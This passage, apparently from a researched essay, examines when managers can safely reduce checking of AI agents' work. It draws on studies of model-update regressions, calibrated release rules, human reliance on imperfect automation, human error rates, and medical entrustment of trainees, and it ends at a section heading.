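A record of checked results describes the agent that produced it, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A newer model that is better overall can still fail at tasks its predecessor did well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a "negative flip". They ran old and new versions of several openly available models on the same questions. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed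 between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In one example, the old model correctly answered that n cars driving each way along a road collide n × n times, and the new one gave a different formula.

The models in this experiment were far smaller than those behind today's leading agents, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the flips weren't limited to questions that were hard for the old model, and none of the warning signs Sheng and Lu tested worked for every task and every update, so a manager can't reliably predict which jobs an agent will start getting wrong after an update.

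*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports the same effect in a more recent commercial model, in a test of how well models judge whether documents match search queries. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had got right. A loss of that size might go unnoticed in an agent with a 60% success rate, because gains on other tasks could offset it. But if an update made an agent with a 98% success rate fail 5.7% of the tasks it used to get right, its success rate would fall to 94.4% even if it now got everything else right.

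For nearly all the model families in that comparison, updates caused many more such losses under one set of instructions than under another. So rewriting a prompt can make the old record weaker evidence even if the model stays the same, and a prompt that worked well with the old model may not work as well with the new one.

Sometimes nobody tells the customer about a change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025. One bug misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests while customers' connection to the service stayed the same. In the authors' own small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but results for the same request varied from run to run, so the failure may have been chance.

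Chishti and colleagues propose that companies test each update before adopting it, with separate pass marks for separate risks. In their example, code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, and the security tests must find no violations. They admit choosing the pass marks in their trial by intuition. If ten security tests find no violations, that shows with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 26%.

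*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new version of its model, until the agent passes validation again. That seems excessive for internal sales summaries. A less disruptive response, borrowed from the factory rules, is to return to normal or tightened checking after any change of model or instructions, and to reduce it again once the agent's results justify it. But if a new model arrives every three months, an agent that gets twenty tasks a week completes only about 260 between changes, and proving a success rate above 98% would require checking more than half of them.

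### Releasing results by a calibrated score

Random sampling gives every result the same chance of being checked. If a signal could identify the results most likely to be right, people could check only the others. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use a second AI model, the verifier, to score each answer between 0 and 1 and comment on its faults. The first model can then revise the answer and try again. A high score doesn't by itself show that an answer is right, so experts have to establish how high the score must be before an answer can be sent out unread.

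The method works as follows:

1. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among unread answers, say 5%, and the risk it will accept of approving a rule that breaks this limit, say 10%. It also lists the candidate rules, each of which combines a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts.
2. It runs the agent on pilot tasks, with a minimum score picked at random for each task. When an answer reaches that score, an expert grades it as right or wrong. The pilot ends after a fixed number of gradings, however they turn out.
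3. For each rule, it calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 5%. It approves the rule only if that probability is very small.
4. From the approved rules, it adopts the one that releases the largest share of tasks. Answers that satisfy the rule go out unread, and all other tasks go to a person. If no rule wins approval, people do everything.

Step 3 uses the same calculation that gave the figure of fourteen in a row. If the true error rate equals the 20% limit, the probability of seeing no errors in n gradings is 0.8ⁿ. But an organisation that tests many rules may approve a bad one by luck, so Cho and Sun require stronger evidence for each. With a 5% limit and a 10% risk of approving a bad rule, a single rule chosen in advance would need 45 correct answers and no errors. In their main experiment, which compared thirty rules, 88 correct answers and no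 errors would guarantee approval for a rule that allows the full ten attempts.

The proof shows that, in this example, the adopted rule's error rate is within the limit with a probability of at least 90%. It requires no assumptions about how the two models work or how good the verifier's scores are. If the verifier is useless, the only effect is that more tasks go to people.

The experiment used 8,495 questions about company financial reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered them, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, verified the answers. On the questions set aside for calibration, 53.6% of first answers were right, rising to 88.65% after ten rounds of revision. Releasing all the revised answers would have given an error rate of 11.35%, more than twice the 5% limit. Releasing an answer only after five scores in a row of at least 0.95 still gave an error rate of 5.7%. Requiring three perfect scores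 in a row gave no errors but released only 1.3% of the answers.

After 1,000 expert gradings, the calibrated method approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions and released 2.5% of answers on average. After 5,000 gradings, it released 24% of answers, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. In nearly every repetition with 5,000 gradings, it selected a rule that allowed ten attempts and required one perfect score.

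Five thousand gradings is a lot for a quarter of the work. One reason for the high number is that answers reach the lower minimum scores far more often, so probably no more than one grading in eight was relevant to the rule the method finally chose. At twenty results a week, the grading would take almost five years. The method suits a bank or an insurer with thousands of similar questions a month better than one manager with a weekly stack of analyses.

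The number of gradings needed also depends heavily on how far the agent's error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 gradings when the true error rate was five percentage points below it and 16,300 when it was one point below. They prove that halving this gap roughly quadruples the number of gradings, and that no other method can avoid this increase. On a set of harder questions with a 5% limit, their method approved none of the rules even after 800 gradings, although the best one had an error rate of about 1.5%.

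The guarantee holds only while the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same stream as the later work, and while both models and the release rule stay the same. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a related rule, for deciding whether a model should answer or abstain, that had been tuned on easier problems. On harder ones, two of the three models tested made several times as many errors as the target allowed. Retuning on 25 newly graded problems brought the errors back under control each time, but the models then answered fewer questions. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching recent results for such drift and recalibrating once it passes a preset level.

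The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. Cho and Sun's experiment used corrected benchmark answers in place of working experts. Their automatic grader at first marked 30% of the answers correct. This rose to 83% after a review by an AI model, with a researcher settling the ambiguous cases. They also dropped 377 questions that had no clear answer, which a company can't do with its customers' questions.

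## Experiments on how people rely on imperfect automation

The formulas for delegating and checking show what a manager should do with an agent of known reliability, but people may not behave that way. Psychologists studied how people use imperfect machines long before language models existed, mostly with alarms and other warning aids in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The best-known threshold from this research is 70% reliability, which is where a warning aid starts to help people, not where they can stop checking it.

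### Where the 70% figure comes from

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined experiments on automated aids that were sometimes wrong, such as one that warned people flying simulated drones of system failures, to find how reliable an aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few more extreme results scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, the share of cases the aid judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence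 interval from 63% to 77%.

People tended to do worse with an aid than alone when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. This figure is roughly comparable to the delegation threshold, but it doesn't support leaving an aid's output unchecked at 70%, because participants in these experiments could see all the raw evidence and knew that the aid made mistakes.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. Rein and colleagues repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis, replacing the original scores with a measure of how much better or worse people did with an aid. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They estimated the break-even point at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. In one visual search experiment, people did much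 better with an aid that was right 67% of the time than without it, while people flying simulated drones did worse with aids that were right 64% of the time.

A reliability of 80% is above both intervals, so an aid that reliable should help on average. But only two of the 34 comparisons, both from the drone experiments, used an aid that was right exactly 80% of the time, and neither found a benefit.

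Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software met the 65% standard if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged as a success, and failed if they counted none of them. An AI agent's success rate similarly depends on its mix of routine and difficult jobs.

### How checking changes as reliability rises

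Other researchers have recorded how people use an aid's advice as well as how well they perform. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combines 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an aid for one of them. Participants could follow the aid blindly or ignore it, and in some studies they could also check its advice against the evidence themselves.

People followed the aid more and checked it less as it became more accurate. For every ten-point rise in the accuracy of alarms, blind following rose by about seven percentage points and cross-checking fell by about five. For the same rise in the accuracy of silences, which meant that all was well, following rose and checking fell by about nine points each. Following and checking were equally common near 70% accuracy for alarms and 60% for silences. Schuler interprets these as the levels at which people switch from checking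 to following, but many people still checked above them. The cross-checking figures come from only three studies of alarms and two of silences.

Schuler fitted straight lines, which cannot show a sudden change at 80% reliability or at any other level. An average could also hide sudden changes by individuals. If one person stops checking at 60% reliability, another at 75% and a third at 90%, the group's average rate of checking falls gradually even though each person stops abruptly.

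There is some evidence that individuals behave this way. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which people ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms of varying accuracy. When participants had no way to verify an alarm, most either responded to at least nine in ten alarms or ignored at least nine in ten. They ignored that many only when half or fewer of the alarms were genuine. When participants could verify alarms, they ignored far fewer, even if verifying took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when the experimenters made their other task more demanding. So how people treat an aid of a given reliability depends partly on whether they can check it and how busy they are.

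How much people rely on automation also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), also in Schuler's review, reducing the accuracy of alarms from 90% to 70% cut blind following by roughly a quarter. When the system stayed silent to indicate that nothing was wrong, reducing the accuracy of that silence from 98% to 93% had the same effect. Gérard and Manzey thought that participants were especially keen to avoid missing a real problem. An agent that reports a job as finished when it isn't makes a similar error to an alarm that stays silent during a real problem, because nothing prompts the manager to check. If managers are like these participants, a few such errors could damage their trust more than a larger number of false warnings.

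### Complacency

People who rely on an aid for long enough may stop noticing its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected was constantly high for some participants, constantly low for others, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

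After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

A manager who reads similar analyses every week between meetings is in much the same position as the participants who had other work to do while using automation of constant reliability. An agent's steady record could therefore make the manager less likely to spot its next error, which would lower the detection rate in the no-check formula.

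### Why finished work is harder to check than an alarm

Schuler explains a widely used scheme that divides automation into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Alarms belong to the second stage, and the person still decides what to do. An AI agent can complete all four stages before anyone looks at the result.

An alarm also conveys a single claim, that something is wrong, which the person can often confirm at a glance. A sales analysis contains hundreds of claims, and some of the most important choices, such as which returns to exclude, may not appear in it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a reviewer who sees that the tests pass and has a short list of an agent's code changes, but may have no way of knowing whether the tests covered the relevant behaviour or whether the list includes the riskiest decisions.

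Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors can accept or reject the software's recommendations. Overreliance means accepting a wrong result that a check could have caught. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites a meta-analysis of tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, in which wrong advice from software made trained people 26% more likely to make an incorrect judgement in their own field. The pathology study also reports mixed evidence on time pressure. People in a hurry relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

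### Losing trust after seeing an error

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

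Later experiments showed that this aversion has limits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants in those experiments usually hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

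Research on warning aids has also found too little trust. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, using an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. They used its advice so inefficiently that they did little better than the worst strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people working together were considerably more efficient. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), whose work Schuler reviews, had people identify vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. Participants reduced their use of the aid more after its reliability fell than they increased it after it rose.

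These findings are compatible with the findings on complacency. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people choosing between a model and a person when they had just seen the model make mistakes, while Parasuraman and colleagues studied busy people who had no choice about using the system. A manager could plausibly make both errors, dismissing a 95% reliable agent after one embarrassing mistake and no longer reading the work of an 80% reliable agent after a good month. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may even continue to depend on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, when they would do better to ignore it.

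### Telling people how accurate the aid is

Schuler reviews mixed evidence on whether telling people an aid's success rate corrects the problems caused by misjudging its reliability. Wang and colleagues (2009) had participants identify targets as friends or enemies with an aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. Participants who knew how often the aid's warnings were right relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. But Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants what share of faults an automated monitor detected, and their performance did not improve. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that a 75% reliable aid was more or less reliable than it was, and this did not change how often they followed it over two to four days.

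One difference may be that Wang and colleagues told people how often the aid's warnings were right, which is what someone looking at a warning needs to know. That number isn't the same as the share of all faults that the aid detects, and it is difficult to work out one from the other. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to interpret test results, the physicians calculated the chance of disease correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. A manager would probably find "sixteen of the last twenty forecasts were right" more useful than an 80% benchmark score, because it is a count and is about the manager's own work.

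In Schuler's experiments, participants who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted to it slightly faster than those who had to learn this from experience. The gain was small because everyone found out after each trial whether the aid had been right. A manager may wait months to find out whether a forecast was right, so an accurate reliability figure at the start could help much more.

*AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes an experiment in which company founders received either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. The optimistic version raised their estimates of how well AI performs by about five percentage points, and their willingness to leave work to AI alone by about four. But founders with similar estimates still differed widely in what they would delegate. Managers who agree that an agent succeeds 80% of the time may therefore still disagree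 about whether to trust it with a task.

### Language models, cheaper checks and higher stakes

People have accepted wrong answers from language models even in their own profession. In a field experiment summarised by Quality Digest, 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some of them using GPT-4, worked on various tasks. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it finished 25% faster and did better work. On one task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they get different tasks wrong. But the experiment shows that people can lose accuracy on a task they would otherwise have done well, because they can't always tell when it is beyond the model's abilities.

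*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which an AI's explanations increased people's overreliance on it, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance by making the answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes that people solved with a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the explanation was easier to check. The size of the reward for a correct answer also affected overreliance, so participants seemed to be weighing the effort of checking against what they stood to gain.

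That is roughly the reasoning in the no-check formula, and it suggests that people over-rely on AI partly because checking takes effort. For the sales analysis, a manager might check more if the agent links each total to the rows behind it than if it adds a page of fluent reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. A manager could write down a rough estimate of the sales total before opening the analysis, which takes a minute and may expose a large error. Doing the whole analysis first would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

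### What happens when an agent is called an employee

In the most relevant recent experiment, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was a human employee called Alex. Within each field, all three groups received the same documents.

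Across all 813 managers, labelling the AI that wrote the documents a "tool" or an "employee" made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The label did matter among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, a group that made up 23% of a larger initial survey. The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. In this subgroup, managers averaged 0.44 when they thought an AI tool had written the documents and about 0.07 less when they thought an AI employee had, which is the 16% drop quoted in news reports.

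| Outcome in companies with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Share of responsibility managers took themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points |

Managers who believed they were supervising an AI employee thus reviewed the documents less well and were more likely to ask for someone else to look at them. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles says that people blame themselves for mistakes they make in a spreadsheet, but might come to blame the spreadsheet if they called it Steve. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin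 made a mistake. Huang and colleagues' model suggests that a manager who feels less responsible will stop checking sooner.

Calling the author a human employee did not produce the same drop. This counts against the argument that managers can treat an 80% reliable agent like a competent colleague, since managers in this subgroup supervised the AI employee and the human employee differently. They seem to have given the AI employee some of a colleague's responsibility while scrutinizing its work less than a colleague's.

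The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The subgroup had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label, if it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey. Companies that put agents on their charts also differ from others in many ways, and Wiles and colleagues could not randomly assign managers to them. The researchers found that the managers' own use of AI, their industry and the size of their company did not explain the pattern, but some other difference may.

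Some accounts of this finding omit its limits. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", but does not mention that the effect appeared only in a minority of companies. Dunham reports that Wiles advises making a named person responsible for each agent's work, which would be sensible even if the effect turned out to be smaller.

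Two results unrelated to the label may matter more to most managers. Even those who thought they were checking a tool's output averaged only 0.48 on the review score, so a quick read by an experienced manager was far from a reliable check. Incentives also strongly affected whether managers asked for a further review. In the group told that a tool had written the documents, 98% wanted one when it was free, but only 45% asked when doing so paid them if they had found fewer than half the errors and penalised them if they had found most.

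### From alarms to four-hour tasks

Most of this research uses events that last seconds, and participants soon learn whether the aid was right. In one driving experiment that Schuler describes, people faced 240 possible collisions lasting 15 seconds each. The 125 participants in Schuler's own experiment used the result of each trial to move closer to the policy that would have scored best. But a manager who receives four-hour analyses may see twenty in a week and never find out that two were wrong. That manager would probably learn from experience more slowly and less accurately, and an early run of good luck could do more harm.

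The losses in a laboratory are also small and fall on the participant instead of an employer. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues comes closest to a real office, but its managers spent only 20 minutes reading unfamiliar documents from an imaginary author. They had no history with ALEX-3, and nobody told them how often its drafts were right, so their behaviour can't show what success rate they would have accepted.

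To find out whether managers check less once an agent is 80% reliable, researchers would have to give them agents with different success rates, such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 98%, and have them work together for months on jobs that matter. They would also have to plant errors or grade every result independently, to tell justified trust from overreliance. None of the experiments here did this. Records of real use cover much longer periods, but nobody assigned the success rates at random, so managers who check less may simply have easier tasks or better agents.

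## What accuracy employers expect of human workers

No employer or professional body seems to use 80% as a general accuracy standard for its staff, and supervisors consider much more than a success rate when they give people more freedom. Measured human success rates range from about 6% to more than 99%, depending on the task and what counts as a failure. The case for relaxing checks on AI agents at 80% nevertheless assumes that a competent employee gets about four jobs in five right, and that managers stop checking people who do.

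### How often people complete whole tasks

The closest human equivalent of an agent's success rate comes from tests in which people attempted the same tasks as agents. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's paid experts succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, on tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours. (In an appendix, they give about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the rate 62%.) On single steps lasting a few seconds, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. That figure excludes five steps that the researchers dropped after more than one person failed them.

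People succeeded less often as the tasks got longer, and their 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a horizon of around eight hours. The pay scheme caused part of the shortfall, because someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on. Some people failed because they lacked the right expertise. Few employers would let an analyst abandon a sales report after ninety minutes because another task looked easier, so the 51% figure probably understates how often the same people would succeed in a job.

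*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much depends on these weak human results. It compares METR's fitted curves for people and models to find the task length beyond which people do better. This was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. But if people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the figure for Claude would fall to 36 minutes. The post concludes that the comparison needs better human data.

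In *OSWorld* (2024), a test of how well agents operate a computer, computer science students who had never used the software completed 72% of the 369 tasks. The tasks involve ordinary programs for browsing, email, documents and spreadsheets, and half of them took the students less than two minutes. The students also completed 88% of 100 simpler web tasks from another test. An office worker who uses the same spreadsheet program every day would presumably do better, so 72% is a poor guide to what an employer would accept.

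### Errors per item and errors per document

Most research on human error counts mistakes per line, cell or field, which makes people look more accurate than counting per document would. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, had staff type in 398 paper questionnaires filled in by hip-surgery patients. Typing each questionnaire once produced eight errors, which made the work 99.96% accurate by data field, 99.83% by question and 98% by questionnaire.

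The gap widens with the length of the document because each item is another chance for error, like each step in a process. If errors are independent, a person with a 1% error rate per item will produce a flawless 100-item document only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 80% of such documents to be flawless, the error rate could be no higher than about 0.22% per item.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects error rates for code from around 10,000 inspections in industry, and for spreadsheets from 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) collects error rates for medical research data from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The last column below applies the same calculation to their rates.

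| Work | Measured error rate | 100-item documents with no error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in data twice and comparing (Garza and colleagues) | 0.14% of fields | 87% |
| Typing in data once (Garza and colleagues) | 0.29% of fields | 75% |
| Writing code (Panko) | 1.9% to 3.7% of lines | 2% to 15% |
| Building a spreadsheet (Panko) | 3.9% of cells | 2% |
| Extracting data from medical records (Garza and colleagues) | 6.57% of fields | 0.1% |

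By this measure, 80% is a demanding standard for people, and only typists whose work is done twice would meet it. The rates are rough. Garza and colleagues warn that different rules for counting errors and fields can change them by a factor of two or more.

Human errors also tend to cluster, so this calculation can make people look less reliable than they are. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that 1.54% of typed values were wrong at a research site where each person's record held about a thousand values. If the errors had been independent, almost every record would have contained at least one, but 56% had none and the rest averaged about 35.

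The definition of failure makes an even larger difference. Panko combined inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 94% of them. Most of the inspections were by commercial auditors who spent days on each spreadsheet. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) examined 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and confirmed each suspected error with the spreadsheet's builder. Nine had no errors. Of the 117 errors in the others, 47 changed no result and most of the rest changed a figure by less than 10%, although the largest came to more than $100 million. Two professional auditors cited in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors.

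About 6% or 36% of spreadsheets made by people, depending on the sample, are therefore free of errors, and about 95% are free of disastrous ones. An agent whose spreadsheets were free of errors 80% of the time would easily beat most people. An agent that made a disastrous error in one spreadsheet in five would do so about four times as often as the auditors estimated people do. Anyone who says an 80% reliable agent is as good as an employee has to specify which kind of failure the 20% refers to.

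### How companies check experienced staff

Software companies know that their programmers make errors in only a few lines per hundred, and they check the code anyway. Panko describes a common method, code inspection, in which a team of three to eight people examines a small part of a program:

1. The team goes through the code line by line, so that everyone understands what it is meant to do.
2. Each inspector searches for errors alone, for about an hour at most and at no more than about 100 lines an hour. Inspectors who go faster or longer find fewer errors.
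3. The team pools its findings, decides which are real errors and rates how serious they are.
4. Someone later confirms that the programmers have corrected them.

A team inspecting code usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors, while one person finds 20% to 40%. Inspection and other tests together remove roughly 90% of errors before delivery. Testing took up 27% to 34% of development resources in a study of 84 projects, and Microsoft's teams reportedly spent 40% to 60% of their working time on it. Panko mentions no success rate at which a good programmer becomes exempt from these checks.

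Spreadsheets are checked much less closely, although people make errors in them about as often. Panko reports that every study since the 1980s has found detailed inspection to be rare. When researchers asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, they typically replied that this would be crazy. Powell and colleagues had the impression that a spreadsheet's quality had little to do with what was at stake. One that scheduled staff for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while some that a financial firm used to calculate taxes in the billions of dollars were full of errors.

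Managers who don't reread employees' work may never have measured its accuracy, so they haven't necessarily found it good enough. The no-check formula may even support checking employees more, which would remove the precedent for leaving an 80% reliable agent unchecked.

### How doctors hand over work to trainees

Medicine has some of the most explicit rules for relaxing supervision. Many training programmes divide a doctor's job into entrustable professional activities, which are pieces of work, such as handing over patients at the end of a shift, that a trainee may do alone after showing the necessary competence. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the five levels of supervision that programmes most often use:

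1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee does the work under direct supervision, and the supervisor steps in without being asked.
3. The trainee does the work, and the supervisor comes quickly on request.
4. The supervisor is further away or reviews the work afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

A trainee moves up these levels separately for each activity, as *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* explains, so a doctor may do one thing alone while still needing direct supervision for another. The differences can persist until the end of training. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating residents in children's medicine had reached the level for unsupervised care of newborns, but only 53% had reached it for behavioural and mental health. (These are shares of trainees,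 not success rates with patients.)

Supervisors consider more than a record of successes when deciding whether to give a trainee more independence. In *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, the criteria include whether trainees present results honestly, admit mistakes, finish on time and know when to seek help. The difficulty of the task and the pace of the work also matter. Competence alone may not be enough for full independence. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors mostly gave indirect supervision to students they rated as competent or nearly so, and left those they rated as advanced or nearly so unsupervised.

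*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* notes that supervisors often decide implicitly what to entrust to a trainee, under pressure to keep the service running. Its example is whether a supervisor who lets a student take the history of a 29-year-old with a cough would allow the same freedom with a 49-year-old who also has chest pain. A workshop in Ireland agreed that first-year doctors should reach the level at which they work with a supervisor "on-site and available, just in case". *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task, and its own checklist sets no clear threshold between the five levels.

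Percentage standards do appear where trainees repeat a single procedure many times. In *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, Ding, Wang and Lin (2026) studied eight doctors learning to guide a camera to the far end of the large bowel. They counted a trainee as competent once at least 18 of the latest 20 attempts had succeeded without help, a 90% standard taken from American professional societies. In a second analysis, they set 80% as the unacceptable success rate. The trainees succeeded unaided in 84% of 1,769 procedures. A supervisor was present at all of them and took over in the other 282.

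Other researchers accept more failures. *Learning curve for flexible bronchoscope-guided orotracheal intubation for anesthesiology residents*, on placing a breathing tube using a camera, treats a 20% failure rate as acceptable because published success rates range from 78% to 100%. *Training and assessment of skills in neuraxial space access* reports failure limits of 10% for epidural injections and 20% for a combined spinal and epidural procedure. An earlier study of epidurals, cited in *Achieving Lumbar Epidural Block Competency in Inexperienced Trainees*, used a limit of 5%.

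An 80% success rate is sometimes acceptable for a trainee, but these figures mark the point at which someone has learned a procedure, and are of little help in deciding when supervisors can stop watching. A failed attempt at these procedures is also usually obvious, so a colleague can take over, whereas nobody may notice that a sales analysis has left out the returns. Even in the colonoscopy study, a good record of reaching the end of the bowel was incomplete evidence of skill, because the trainees showed no robust improvement at finding the growths they were looking for.

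### Where an agent differs from an employee

Suppose an employee and an agent each get sixteen of twenty sales analyses right. The employee warns the manager about three of the four faulty ones, while the agent submits all four without a warning. A manager who checks only the work that comes with a warning passes on one faulty analysis from the employee and four from the agent. Among analyses submitted without a warning, 94% of the employee's are right, compared with 80% of the agent's.

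An agent can also ask for help, and OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks and lets agents declare that a task can't be done. METR says its time horizon tests include no tasks with back-and-forth between the agent and a person. A success rate alone doesn't show how often an agent's faulty results come with a warning, so a manager would have to measure that separately.

Panko argues that people are aware of very few of the errors they make, so their ability to notice their own errors is a smaller advantage than it might seem. In one study he cites, researchers feared that drivers would press the wrong pedal too rarely to measure, but found that it happened about once an hour. People do catch some errors by rereading their work, even when nothing seems wrong. But omissions are especially hard to spot, and spreadsheet developers tend to be confident in work that contains errors. If an employee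 doesn't mention a problem, that is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Employees also learn from correction. In *Predictive factors affecting cecal intubation failure in colonoscopy trainees*, four trainees' average success rate rose from 62% in their first 50 procedures to 93% after 250. A manager might reasonably give an 80% reliable newcomer more freedom partly because they expect that person to improve within six months. An agent may keep making the same mistake, such as misreading a column, until someone changes its instructions or its model. But people's improvement levels off. Panko reports that error rates hardly fall after about six months' experience, and *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience made errors about as often as beginners.

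Faults shared by every copy of an agent are a greater concern. If a company replaces twenty analysts with twenty copies of one agent, a mistake that one analyst would have made may appear in every department's figures on the same day. Using agents built on different models may help less than expected. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, although some of this correlation reflects that long tasks are hard for all of them.

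People also tend to miss the same errors as each other. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If the team members' misses had been independent, the teams would have found about 95%. A second person still catches some of the errors the first one missed, but a second copy of the same agent may catch none of them.

Finally, an employee can answer for a mistake. Someone who sends out a wrong total may have to explain it to the client, and risks their reputation and perhaps their job. Medical supervisors hand over a little more responsibility, along with more freedom, at each level. An agent can't answer for its mistakes, so responsibility stays with whoever delegated the work. If managers feel less responsible when their company calls the agent an employee, as some did in the ALEX-3 experiment, there may be nobody with a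 strong reason to check its work.

### Why agents are easier to test

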